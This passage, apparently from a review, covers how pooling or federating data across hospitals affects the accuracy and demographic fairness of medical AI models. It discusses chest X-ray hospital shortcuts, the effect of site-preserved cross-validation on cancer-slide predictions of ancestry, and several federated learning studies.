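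Most of the improvement also came early. A preliminary model trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites was far better than the starting model, but training on the full federation, with more than twice as many cases, brought no significant further gain on scans from outside the network. Pati and colleagues point out that the preliminary model's outlines already matched the reference outlines about as closely as experts' outlines match one another. The scaling laws in the previous section predict the same flattening. The later sites may still have helped patients who were rare in the first 35, since an average over all cases could hide that.

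One site had drawn its reference outlines wrongly. The organisers found this only after training, when they looked for sites where the shared model scored badly. The site had only 46 cases, too few to visibly harm the shared model, which kept improving elsewhere. This is the favourable case described earlier, in which correct labels from other institutions outweigh one institution's errors.

### Blood-donation centres in England

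*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of joint training evening out performance between sites. The study trained models to recognise iron deficiency from a routine blood count, using 54,446 samples from 35,315 donors at 25 donation centres in the INTERVAL clinical trial. It simulated the federation by dividing the data by centre, as if each centre had kept its own. Unlike plain federated averaging, the method gives each centre its own version of the model, which training pulls towards what the other centres' models have learned.

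The average AUC rose from 0.845 with local models to 0.872 with the shared model, the same as for a centralised model. AUC improved at 24 of the 25 centres, and the one that got worse had the best local model. The standard deviation of AUC between centres fell from 0.029 to 0.020. Across English regions, the gap between the best and worst median AUC fell from 0.117 to 0.065.

Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues also found that weak centres gained most, with a correlation of −0.74 between a centre's local AUC and its gain. That number is less impressive than it looks. The gain is the federated AUC minus the local AUC, so a centre whose local AUC is low by bad luck will automatically show a large gain. Suppose that a centre's local and federated AUCs had nothing to do with each other. With the reported spreads, the correlation between local AUC and gain would still be

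$$\frac{-0.029}{\sqrt{0.029^2 + 0.020^2}} \approx -0.82$$

The narrower spread is better evidence because it does not depend on this subtraction. It means that how well the model works for someone depends less on where they give blood, which is the site fairness introduced earlier.

### Hospitals that already have enough records

The largest recent study of intensive care suggests that not every institution should join a network, though the blood-donation result might suggest otherwise. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used 122,251 hospital stays from the University of Chicago Medical Center and Northwestern Medicine, both in Chicago, and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The model treats a patient's record as a sequence of events, such as a laboratory order or a transfer between wards, and learns to predict the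 next event much as a language model predicts the next word. A simple classifier then uses the model's internal summary of the first 24 hours to predict 12 later outcomes, including death, ventilation and dangerously low blood pressure.

Across the three systems, local models had an average AUC of 0.810 and a centralised model 0.816. The centralised model's gain was 0.004 at the University of Chicago, 0.009 at Northwestern and 0.003 at Beth Israel Deaconess. In a shorter training run, the best federated method changed the AUC by +0.001, −0.002 and −0.008 respectively, compared with local models. The choice of method mattered more than the choice to federate, since another way of combining the updates produced models with AUCs 0.13 to 0.17 lower than the centralised model's.

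Joint training did help when records were scarce. Burkhart and colleagues repeated the local training with progressively smaller samples and compared the results with a model trained only on the other two systems' records. At the smallest sample sizes, the outside model usually performed better. Local models became competitive after about 3,000 patients, although this threshold varied by hospital and by measure. Burkhart and colleagues suggest that beyond this point, outside records may be redundant or even conflicting, because hospitals differ in whom they treat, how they treat them and how often staff take measurements.

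Federated learning can give large hospitals a worse model than training on their own records. Kazlouski, Montoya Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards practical federated learning and evaluation for medical prediction models*, compared local, federated and centralised models for men who might need a prostate biopsy. They used 11 datasets from eight countries, ranging from 133 to 1,640 patients. The average AUC was 0.840 with local models, 0.842 with federated learning and 0.847 with a centralised model. But in the three largest datasets, from Spain, Korea and Germany, the federated model did significantly worse than the local one.

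Kazlouski and colleagues then compared contributing to a shared model with using one that other hospitals had trained. The average benefit of contributing was almost zero (0.842 against 0.839), and it was smallest for the hospitals with the fewest patients. This is probably because federated averaging weights each hospital by its number of records. The hospital with 133 patients holds about 2.4% of the 5,624 records, so its patients barely influence the shared model.

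The gain also depends on the kind of model. In *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) studied 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated learning raised the average AUC by 0.002 for logistic regression, 0.053 for random forests and 0.060 for a small neural network. Logistic regression has one coefficient per input, and such a simple model has little variance, so adding other hospitals' records reduces it only slightly. The prostate model had only nine parameters, which may be why its gains were so small.

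The significant gains in Brazil were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. The smallest hospital, with 86 patients, gained 0.37 with the random forest, but its test set had about 17 patients and the confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 0.63. For most hospitals, the confidence interval for the gain included zero. The neural network had the best average but also the largest drop, 0.088 at one hospital. Wichmann and colleagues nevertheless call federated learning an "equity-enabling mechanism", meaning that it helps hospitals with little data.

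### More hospitals with the same number of records

All these comparisons change two things at once, because a joint model learns from more records and more varied ones. *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* (Schinkel, Bennis and colleagues, 2023) kept the number of training records fixed. Its models predicted whether an emergency department patient's blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, would come back positive. One model learned from 6,000 patients at a university hospital in Amsterdam. Two others learned from 3,000 of that hospital's patients plus 3,000 from a second hospital, either Zaans Medical Center in the Netherlands or Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The study then tested each mixed model on patients from the third hospital, which had contributed none of that model's training data.

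On 27,706 patients in Boston, the mixed Dutch model had an AUC of 0.756 and the single-hospital model 0.739, a difference of 0.017 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.024). On 5,961 patients at Zaans, the model from Amsterdam and Boston scored 0.752 against 0.742, which was not significant. So training on data from more than one hospital can help even when it adds no records, but the benefit here was small and significant in only one of the two tests.

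Schinkel and colleagues also did not train a model on 6,000 patients from Zaans alone. If Zaans patients resemble Boston patients more than patients at the Amsterdam university hospital do, the first result could come from the Zaans data itself rather than from the mixture.

Despite its higher AUC, the mixed Dutch model was also less well calibrated in Boston than the single-hospital model, and it overstated the risk for the few patients with high predicted probabilities. Schinkel and colleagues suspect that the hospitals' different rates of positive cultures caused the miscalibration.

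### Equality between hospitals and equality between groups

None of these seven studies breaks its main results down by race, ethnicity or income.

| Study | Results broken down by | Demographic inputs to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dayan and colleagues | Institution, severity, COVID-19 test result | Age |
| Pati and colleagues | Site, part of the tumour | None, scans only |
| Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues | Donation centre, region | None, blood counts only |
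| Burkhart and colleagues | Hospital system | Age, sex, race, ethnicity |
| Kazlouski and colleagues | Hospital | Age |
| Wichmann and colleagues | Hospital | Age, sex |
| Schinkel and colleagues | Hospital | None listed |

Results by hospital do carry some information about groups, though, when hospitals serve different populations. Burkhart and colleagues report that African Americans made up 55% of patients at the University of Chicago, 12% at Northwestern and 7% at Beth Israel Deaconess. These shares and the patient counts imply that the University of Chicago had about 54% of the African American patients in the data, compared with 9% of the White patients.

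Patients were sharply sorted by race across the three systems, and the University of Chicago also had the lowest local AUC (0.801, against 0.809 and 0.821). Under these conditions, joint training could narrow a racial gap without changing anything inside a hospital, but a rough calculation shows no narrowing. Averaging the local AUCs according to where each group's patients were treated gives 0.806 for African American patients and 0.812 for White patients. The same averages for the centralised model are 0.812 and 0.819. Both groups gain slightly, and the gap goes from 0.006 to 0.007, a change far smaller than the uncertainty in each system's AUC (about ±0.013).

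The calculation covers only the part of the gap that comes from where people are treated, and it assumes each model works equally well for both groups within a hospital. Burkhart and colleagues could check that assumption directly, because they have each patient's race, which the model also receives as an input.

The hospital's size explains this result. The University of Chicago is the smallest of the three systems, but it has 22,000 patients, enough that outside data adds little. Joint training most helps hospitals with few records, and those are not always the hospitals that treat disadvantaged groups. A big urban hospital with mostly Black patients may gain almost nothing, while a small hospital in a wealthy suburb gains a lot. The case for pooling as a way to reduce bias is strongest at hospitals that have few records and also treat disadvantaged groups, such as a small rural hospital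 whose patients are mostly poor.

A shared model can also apply one hospital's conventions to another's patients. Burkhart and colleagues sorted laboratory values and vital signs into ten bands, using cut-offs from the Boston training data, where 7% of patients were African American. They used the same bands in Chicago, and acknowledge that this may have affected the institutions differently. Bands that suit Boston's patients could hide important differences among Chicago's.

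### A whole country's records

Foresight, a project of University College London and King's College London, comes close to the fullest form of pooling, a single model that learns from the whole population. The British Heart Foundation announced it in 2025 in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. At the time, its training data covered 57 million people in England, with personal details such as names removed. Like the model in Chicago and Boston, Foresight learns to predict the next medical event from earlier ones. Its researchers hope it will show doctors where to step in early, which could save lives.

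A pool like this could help minority groups because it includes almost everyone. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about 570,000 people in the data, enough to remove most of the error from small samples. But the group would still make up only 1% of the records, and if doctors across the country diagnosed its members late, the labels would reflect that bias.

It is not known whether Foresight works better for minorities than a smaller model would, and the project was paused before it could settle much. Digital Health reported in June 2025, in *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, that NHS England had paused development. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, which represent doctors, said nobody had told it that the model was being trained on family doctors' records collected for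 COVID-19 research. medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, says in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the project's own preprint shows no evidence of success. medConfidential is a critic of such projects, so its claim needs checking against the preprint's figures. NHS England's undated *Foresight AI case study* lists the project as "currently paused".

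## Chest X-rays from four hospital systems

Researchers can study demographic groups more closely with chest X-rays than with the hospital networks' data, because several hospitals have published large collections with patients' age and sex and, in two cases, their race. Most of the research uses four collections. MIMIC-CXR comes from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital in California, ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, and PadChest from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. Software produced most of the diagnostic labels by searching radiologists' reports for the names of conditions.

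Developers want to combine these collections because a model trained on one often fails on another. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of neural network on each collection. A widely used type, trained on MIMIC, had an average AUC of 0.873 on MIMIC but 0.516 on CheXpert, barely better than guessing. The drop was smaller between some collections, such as NIH and PadChest, where the same type of network fell from 0.914 to 0.882.

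In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied 158,323 X-rays from three institutions. They found that a model trained on two sources had higher average accuracy across both than a model trained on either alone. Two later studies examined more than average accuracy, and their results seem to conflict.

### Smaller gaps between the sexes and between age groups

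In *CheXclusion* (2020), Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and all three together. They measured the gap in true-positive rate (sensitivity) between men and women, and between the best-served and worst-served of five age bands. The table gives the average gap over all the labels in each collection. Its last column is recalculated from their published AUCs, using only the seven diseases that all the collections label.

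| Training data | Images | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Average AUC, all labels | Average AUC, seven shared diseases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 0.190 | 0.413 | 0.840 | 0.851 |
| CheXpert | 223,648 | 0.062 | 0.270 | 0.805 | 0.816 |
| MIMIC | 371,858 | 0.072 | 0.245 | 0.834 | 0.857 |
| All three | 707,626 | 0.045 | 0.215 | 0.859 | 0.854 |

The combined model had the smallest gaps for both sex and age. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that combining large datasets reduced the bias that comes from how each hospital collects its data.

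The comparison is weaker than it looks because the combined model predicted only the eight labels that all three collections share (the seven diseases and "no finding"), while the others predicted 14. The combined model's lead over MIMIC in average AUC disappears when both are judged on the same diseases, as the last column shows. The gaps are also hard to compare, since MIMIC's widest gap between the sexes was on a label that the combined model did not predict.

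Each model was also tested on different patients, drawn from the same collection as its training data. Chance alone nearly always produces some gap between the best and worst of five groups, and the gap is larger when the groups are small. On NIH images, the age gap for emphysema was 1.00, meaning the model found every case in one age band and none in another. Only 1% of NIH patients were over 80, so a handful of cases could produce that result. The gaps may be narrower in the combined data partly because its test set was bigger.

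Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had race and insurance data only for MIMIC. The average gap between racial groups there was 0.226, with Hispanic patients most often below the median and White patients most often at or above it. The average gap between insurance groups was 0.100, and patients on Medicaid did worst. They could not test whether combining hospitals narrowed either gap.

The combined model's gap was 38% smaller than MIMIC's for sex and 12% smaller for age, and there was no combined result for race. The combined collection was also the largest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of size. Later papers sometimes overstate the result. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) cites it as evidence that mixing sources halved the gaps for sex, age and race, and that diversity matters more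 than size.

### Lower accuracy after adding a hospital

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the same three collections plus PadChest. They trained one model on one hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's, then tested both on the same set of test images from both hospitals. Four starting hospitals, three possible additions and nine labels gave 108 settings.

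They divided the test images into four groups by which of the two hospitals the image came from and whether the person had the condition. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings (43%), even though the test included that hospital, which favoured pooling. When Compton and colleagues randomly discarded images to keep the two-hospital training set no larger than the one-hospital set, accuracy fell in 51% of settings. More variety without more images was therefore about as likely to lower accuracy as to raise it, and some of the benefit in the main experiment came from having more images.

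The effect depended on the disease. Adding a hospital almost always helped for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), but for pneumonia it rarely helped and often made results considerably worse. Pneumonia was harder to diagnose, with a median worst-group accuracy of 0.16, against 0.36 for cardiomegaly. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network may rely more on other clues when the disease itself is hard to see.

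### How the hospital becomes a shortcut

In MIMIC, 6.82% of about 243,000 images have a pneumonia label, compared with 1.31% of about 113,000 in NIH. Within either collection alone, the hospital does not help predict that label.

In the combined MIMIC and NIH data, MIMIC supplies 92% of the pneumonia cases (about 16,600, against 1,500 from NIH) but only 68% of the images. A model that used no information from the lungs and ranked every MIMIC image above every NIH image would have an AUC of 0.62 on the combined data but only 0.5 within each hospital.

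A network can also combine this clue with signs of disease in the lungs. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. Given the two hospitals' pneumonia rates, a MIMIC patient with the shadow has a 42% chance of pneumonia and an NIH patient has a 12% chance. If the network flags everyone above 30%, it will flag the MIMIC patient but not the NIH patient, even if their lungs look identical.

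These probabilities are correct for the joint collection, and using them lowers the average error, so ordinary training pushes the network towards them. This makes predictions worse for patients who are exceptions at their hospital, namely NIH patients with pneumonia and MIMIC patients without it. The skin-lesion source described earlier, in which every image was benign, is an extreme case of the same problem.

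The two rates may not reflect how common pneumonia is. Rafferty and Rajan show a MIMIC report in which the radiologist found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the software labelled the image as pneumonia. If the software makes this mistake more often with one hospital's reports, the hospital predicts the label for a reason unrelated to illness.

The shortcut requires the network to recognise the hospital, which is easy. Compton and colleagues trained a network to identify which of four hospitals an image came from, using only the 8 by 8 pixels at its centre. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also trained networks to detect disease, and a simple classifier could use those networks' internal representations to tell hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals that were not in the networks' training data. The same representations gave only 70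 to 80% accuracy on the disease. Cancer slides also contain similar traces of the hospital they came from.

To check whether the networks used the shortcut, Compton and colleagues compared patients for whom it gives the right answer with patients for whom it gives the wrong one. In 37 of the 47 settings where adding a hospital did harm, accuracy rose for the first group and fell for the second. Better recognition of the disease should not lower accuracy for either group.

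The loss of accuracy among patients the shortcut gets wrong is partly a result of how Compton and colleagues selected the settings. They had chosen settings in which the worst group did worse, and in 44 of the 47 that group was one the shortcut gets wrong, so in those 44 at least one such group had to lose accuracy. The rise in accuracy among the other patients is more informative, and it is what we would expect if the networks were using the hospital to make predictions.

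The disease rates also support this. For most diseases, the rarer the condition was at the added hospital relative to the original one, the more the addition lowered worst-group accuracy. Adding NIH, which has low rates of most conditions, lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of settings, compared with 33% for MIMIC.

The results from *CheXclusion* and Compton and colleagues can both be true. If a joint model misses more pneumonia at NIH, but equally often in men and women, worst-group accuracy falls while the gap between the sexes stays the same. Compton and colleagues made the cleaner comparison because they tested both models on the same images. But their groups combine hospital and diagnosis, so their results do not directly show what happened to any racial group.

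### Balancing the disease rates

An obvious remedy is to make the disease equally common at both hospitals before training. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding healthy images from the hospital with the lower rate. Raising NIH's pneumonia rate to MIMIC's 6.82% this way would require discarding about 91,000 of NIH's 113,000 images, while keeping all of the roughly 1,500 pneumonia images.

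Balancing usually helped where the shortcut had done harm: the balanced pair had higher worst-group accuracy than the unbalanced pair in 45 of those 47 settings. But it beat the model trained on a single hospital in only 33 of the 47, so in the other 14 the developer would have done better not to add the second hospital. In the 61 settings where adding a hospital had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26.

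Balancing can lower worst-group accuracy partly because it leaves less training data. When Compton and colleagues kept all the training sets the same size, the share of settings in which this happened fell from 27% to 16%.

The other reason is that balancing removes the link between hospital and disease across the whole collection, but not necessarily among images that look alike. Suppose a grey patch on an X-ray can come either from disease or from hospital B's scanner. Among images with the patch, those from hospital B are less likely to show disease, because the scanner may have caused the patch instead. This remains true after balancing, so a network that cannot clearly tell which hospital an image came from may still misread the patch. Consistent with this, balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where the hospital was hardest to identify from the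 network's representations (93% of the time, compared with 99%).

### When the shortcut becomes a racial gap

The shortcut can create a racial gap only if the hospitals have different racial mixes, as hospitals A and B did in the earlier example. The shortcut makes the model miss more ill people at the hospital with the lower recorded rate of the disease, so the gap disadvantages the racial groups overrepresented there.

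MIMIC and CheXpert make a useful example because both record race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the racial make-up of each. Based on those figures and the size of each collection, MIMIC holds about 82% of the two collections' images of Black patients, 63% of those of White patients and 32% of those of Asian patients.

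Pneumonia is more common in MIMIC (6.82% against 2.43%), while pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, is more common in CheXpert (40.28% against 23.18%). Suppose that the shortcut leads a joint model to find 70% of ill patients at the hospital with the higher rate and 50% at the other, that it treats all races equally within each hospital, and that each hospital's disease rate is the same for every race. The joint model would then find these shares of ill patients:

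| Condition | Black patients | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (rarer in CheXpert) | 69% | 67% | 61% |
| Pleural effusion (rarer in MIMIC) | 55% | 60% | 66% |

The same shortcut therefore puts Asian patients at a disadvantage for one condition and Black patients for the other.

The detection rates in this illustration are assumed, but a recent study found a pattern that fits it. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, built 117 chest X-ray models, each a simple classifier on top of an existing image network. They trained each classifier on images from several hospitals and used the same cut-off for every patient. Across all the test patients, the race with the most false alarms had a median of 21 more per 100 healthy X-rays than the race with the fewest. The difference was 12 within MIMIC and 6 within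 CheXpert.

Much of the overall racial gap seems to come from the hospitals. All of the Hispanic test patients were from MIMIC, and 77% of the Asian ones were from CheXpert. One model for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, gave false alarms on 34% of X-rays from Asian patients without the condition and 11% of those from Hispanic patients without it. The recorded rate of pneumothorax is more than twice as high in CheXpert as in MIMIC, so we would expect a gap in this direction if the model used the hospital as a shortcut. However, Lotfinia and colleagues did not test for the shortcut. CheXpert's test set also has no Hispanic patients, which by itself tends to shrink the difference between its highest and lowest groups.

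Lotfinia and colleagues also found a significant racial difference in AUC in 40 of the 117 models across all patients, but in none within either hospital. They conclude that race groups differ more in error rates at the shared cut-off than in how well the models rank patients within each group. Those counts overstate the evidence for equal ranking. The median AUC difference was about the same within MIMIC (0.060) as across all patients (0.059), and it may have lost significance within MIMIC because the groups were smaller.

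Within each hospital, the race with fewer false alarms did not necessarily get better results from the models. Among MIMIC patients under 40, the models gave false alarms on 13% of healthy X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from White patients, but they also found only 50% of the disease in Hispanic patients, against 70% in White patients. Because Hispanic patients had lower scores overall, using the same cut-off for both groups gave them fewer false alarms but missed more of their disease.

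Pooling data is a roundabout way to fix a badly placed cut-off. A hospital could instead set its own cut-off for a joint model, which might remove much of the difference between hospitals, though not the difference between races within a hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend checking the cut-offs before retraining, but they did not test new ones. They did train some of the underlying image networks on equal numbers of images from each racial category. The median false-alarm gap within hospitals was then 0.096, about the same as the 0.093 for a network with random, untrained parameters.

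### Models that are fair at one hospital and unfair at the next

Models can also use race as a shortcut when differences between hospitals play no part. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC for four labels, then froze each model's internal representation and trained a second, simple model to predict the patient's age, sex and race from it. The representations contained a great deal of information about all three. Models that encoded more of this information also had wider gaps between groups in how often they missed illness. For effusion and race, the correlation was 0.71.

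Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network can encode race without using it, and a correlation across models does not prove that the encoding causes the gap. But methods that target the shortcut narrowed the gaps. Some gave more weight to the groups on which the model performed worst, and others penalised the network whenever a second network could guess the patient's group from its representation. For cardiomegaly, the standard models' rate of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and patients under 40. Some corrected models closed this gap with a similar overall AUC, although for other labels fairer error rates came with worse calibration between groups.

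These corrections did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the MIMIC models on five outside collections, over 16 combinations of label and demographic attribute. The models with the best overall accuracy in Boston also tended to be the most accurate elsewhere. But in five of the 16 combinations, the models with the smallest fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere had only a weak positive correlation. Only one of the outside collections, CheXpert, records race, so the evidence on racial gaps comes from a single transfer between two American hospitals.

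A model's error rates can differ between groups at a new hospital because the images there are harder to classify for one group than for another. Yang and colleagues trained a model on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with nothing wrong. On CheXpert, it wrongly cleared ill men and ill women equally often. On MIMIC, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

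Choosing the model with the smallest gap at the training hospitals was therefore not the best way to get a fair model for other hospitals. Models whose representations contained the least information about patients' demographics had smaller gaps there on average. This supports removing demographic information, but *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) warns that doing so can create new bias.

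Removing traces of the hospital has had mixed results too. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, trained networks on unlabelled NIH and CheXpert images, then added a penalty for revealing the hospital. A simple classifier's accuracy at naming the hospital fell from 98.9% to 85.0%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing. The AUC for pneumonia on a third collection fell from 0.780 to 0.724 and varied much more between training runs.

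Haoran Zhang, a lead author on the study by Yang and colleagues, says in Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that hospitals should test any outside model on their own patients and, when they have enough data, train their own. For large hospitals, his advice agrees with the results from Chicago and Boston, where joint training added little.

Yang and colleagues trained each model on a single hospital's images, so they did not test whether a pooled model would stay fair at a new hospital. Later work gives little reason to expect that scale alone would solve the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, on five X-ray collections from several countries. The model missed illness more often in women, younger people and Black patients, and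 its gaps between groups were larger than those of radiologists. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) found that training on two collections of eye images did not improve accuracy on a third. On one of the collections, the AUC was about 0.49 whether the networks were trained on one source or two.

Some researchers have had more success by controlling what the extra data contains. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that adding computer-generated X-rays to training reduced the gap in missed illness between the best-served and worst-served subgroups by 20.3%, to 0.346. *CIPHER* (2026), which uses a method built on causal interventions, also reports narrower gaps, along with higher average AUC under distribution shift.

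## Cancer slides that reveal the hospital and the patient's ancestry

Pathologists diagnose nearly all cancers by looking at a thin slice of the tumour under a microscope. Many neural networks built for the same job were trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of more than 20,000 scanned slides covering 24 types of tumour, with clinical and genetic data on the patients. More than 140 hospitals and other institutions supplied the slides, so the data are already pooled. Researchers have also worked out many of the patients' ancestry from their DNA, so they can check what a network learns about ancestry as well as cancer.

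### The hospital's signature

Laboratory staff freeze the tissue or preserve it in formalin, slice it, stain it with purple and pink dyes, and scan it. Hospitals differ at every step. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) used slides from more than 3,000 patients with six kinds of cancer to test whether a network could tell from these differences where a slide came from.

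The network distinguished each hospital's slides from all the others very accurately, with an average AUC ranging from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for a common kidney cancer. A network that received only facts about the patient and tumour, such as age, ancestry and stage, averaged 0.623. The hospitals treat different patients, but those differences seem to explain only a small part of the first network's accuracy.

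Laboratories often try to remove such differences with colour normalisation, which adjusts each slide's colours to a common standard. Howard and colleagues tried several versions, including turning the slides grey. The average AUC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every method, partly because texture also varies between hospitals and colour correction barely changes it.

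They also created an artificial signature in breast cancer slides from a single hospital. They picked 23 of 69 patients at random and raised the colour values of those patients' slides by at most 5%. A network then identified the 23 perfectly. Converting the slides to grey reduced the AUC only to 0.934.

A network can learn these signatures without being told to look for them. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) compared two networks of identical design, one trained to recognise everyday objects and the other to recognise types of cancer on the archive's slides. A small classifier then used each network's internal representations to identify a slide's hospital among the 24 institutions that supplied the most slides. It was right 70% of the time with the network trained on everyday objects and 86% of the time with the one trained on cancer slides.

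The network had therefore learned about hospitals while learning about cancer. The archive makes this likely, since 57 of its 141 institutions supplied slides of only one type of cancer, so recognizing one of those hospitals is enough to identify the cancer. Dehkharghanian and colleagues conclude that the network used the hospital to classify cancers, the same shortcut that Compton and colleagues found in chest X-rays. But a network trained on slides probably describes every aspect of a slide in more detail than one trained on everyday photographs, whether or not it uses the hospital to make predictions, and this could explain some of the difference.

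### From the hospital to the patient's ancestry

The hospitals in the archive serve very different populations. In the breast cancer collection, the University of Chicago was the only hospital where most patients had African ancestry.

Suppose an archive covers three hospitals with 100 patients each, of whom 60, 10 and 5 respectively have African ancestry. A network that recognises only the hospital can rank everyone at the first above everyone at the second, and everyone at the second above everyone at the third. Its AUC for ancestry would be 0.83, even though it had learned nothing about how tissue differs between people.

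The usual way of testing a network hides this problem. In threefold cross-validation, researchers split the patients into three parts, train on two, test on the third, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. If they split the patients without regard to hospital, most hospitals appear in both the training and the test data, so a network that recognises the hospital gets a high test score.

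Howard and colleagues propose site-preserved cross-validation, which puts all of a hospital's patients into the same part. The network then always faces hospitals it has never seen. The difficulty is that hospitals differ in size and in their patients, so a careless division could leave one part with nearly all the cases of a rare mutation. Their method chooses the division that minimises

$$\sum_{f}\sum_{c}\left(\sum_{s} m_{s,c}\, n_{s,f} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s} n_{s,f}\right)^2$$

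Here $n_{s,f}$ is the number of patients at hospital $s$ in category $f$, for example those with the mutation. The variable $m_{s,c}$ is 1 if hospital $s$ goes into part $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the number of parts. Each hospital must go into exactly one part. The expression in brackets is how far a part's count for a category is from an equal share.

For example, five hospitals might have 30, 20, 10, 25 and 5 patients with a mutation, and 70, 40, 30, 60 and 10 without it. If the first hospital forms one part, the second and third form another, and the last two form a third, every part has 30 patients with the mutation and 70 without, so the sum is zero. Howard and colleagues found a perfect division for 32 of the 58 features they studied. The parts were badly unbalanced for seven features, all in the colorectal cancer collection, to which fewer hospitals had contributed.

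They then trained two sets of networks to predict each feature, one with the same hospitals in the training and test data and one with different hospitals in each. The table gives the AUC for ancestry and some of the other features whose AUC fell most when the hospitals were kept separate.

| Feature | Cancer | Hospitals shared | Hospitals separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
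| Genetic ancestry | Squamous lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| No progression within three years | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mutation in the gene RHOA | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mutation in the gene PIK3R1 | Squamous lung | 0.614 | 0.386 |

For breast and squamous lung cancer, the AUC for ancestry fell to chance, so nearly everything those networks had learned about ancestry was information about hospitals. Ancestry remained detectable in colorectal cancer, but that was the collection where the method had trouble dividing the hospitals evenly.

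Networks trained on other slides from the University of Chicago labelled its patients of European ancestry as African more often than networks trained without any of its slides. The difference was statistically significant, but Howard and colleagues calculated it over 2,206 small image tiles from only 20 patients, three of whom had European ancestry. Tiles from one patient resemble each other, so the evidence is much weaker than the number of tiles suggests.

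Separating the hospitals may not remove every trace of ancestry. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients of New York's Mount Sinai health system, which stains and scans its slides centrally, in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*. Their networks could still predict patients' self-reported race, with an average AUC of 0.662 across 25 organs. The AUC ranged from 0.526 for the pancreas to 0.793 for skin, where pigment is one possible clue. For breast it was 0.750, or 0.743 when comparing only patients with similar diagnoses.

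This seems to contradict the 0.507 for breast cancer in the archive. The Mount Sinai data included about 29,000 breast cases of known race, compared with 905 patients in the archive, and a network may need that many cases to learn a faint difference in tissue. Reported race is also not the same as genetic ancestry, and the Mount Sinai slides include healthy and benign tissue. But Chen, Verma and colleagues divided their data by patient, not by clinic, and had no outside hospital to test on, so differences in how clinics take biopsies, or in whom doctors choose to biopsy, could account for some of the signal.

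### Findings that disappear at new hospitals

The 58 features included ancestry, mutations, tumour stage and survival. Separating the hospitals lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, with changes ranging from a fall of 0.291 to a rise of 0.042. The networks could predict 56 of the features better than chance when hospitals were shared. Separating the hospitals lowered the AUC for 51 of those 56 and left 20 undetectable.

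When a paper reports that a network can predict a mutation from slides in a pooled archive, but slides from the same hospitals were in both the training and test data, there is a substantial chance that the finding would not hold at a new hospital. The risk depends on the feature. Predictions with a visible basis in the tissue held up well, including tumour grade and whether a breast cancer was lobular or ductal. So did predictions of some genetic features, such as BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer. Predicting survival is especially risky, because the stage at which patients arrive and the treatment they receive vary by hospital, and both affect how long they live.

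Some AUCs in the table are below 0.5. This can happen when a clue to the hospital misleads the network. For example, if the training hospitals with darker stains had more cases of a mutation but the test hospital with darker stains had fewer, the network would do worse than guessing. It can also happen by chance, and Howard and colleagues point out that some of these mutations are rare.

Site-preserved cross-validation also has weaknesses. If a real link between tissue and outcome exists only among one hospital's patients, the method will make it look false. It also can't detect quirks shared by the whole archive, which is why Howard and colleagues still regard testing on separate data as the gold standard. They cite earlier work in which a network could predict genetic changes in the archive's breast cancers, but up to 32% of those changes were undetectable in two outside collections.

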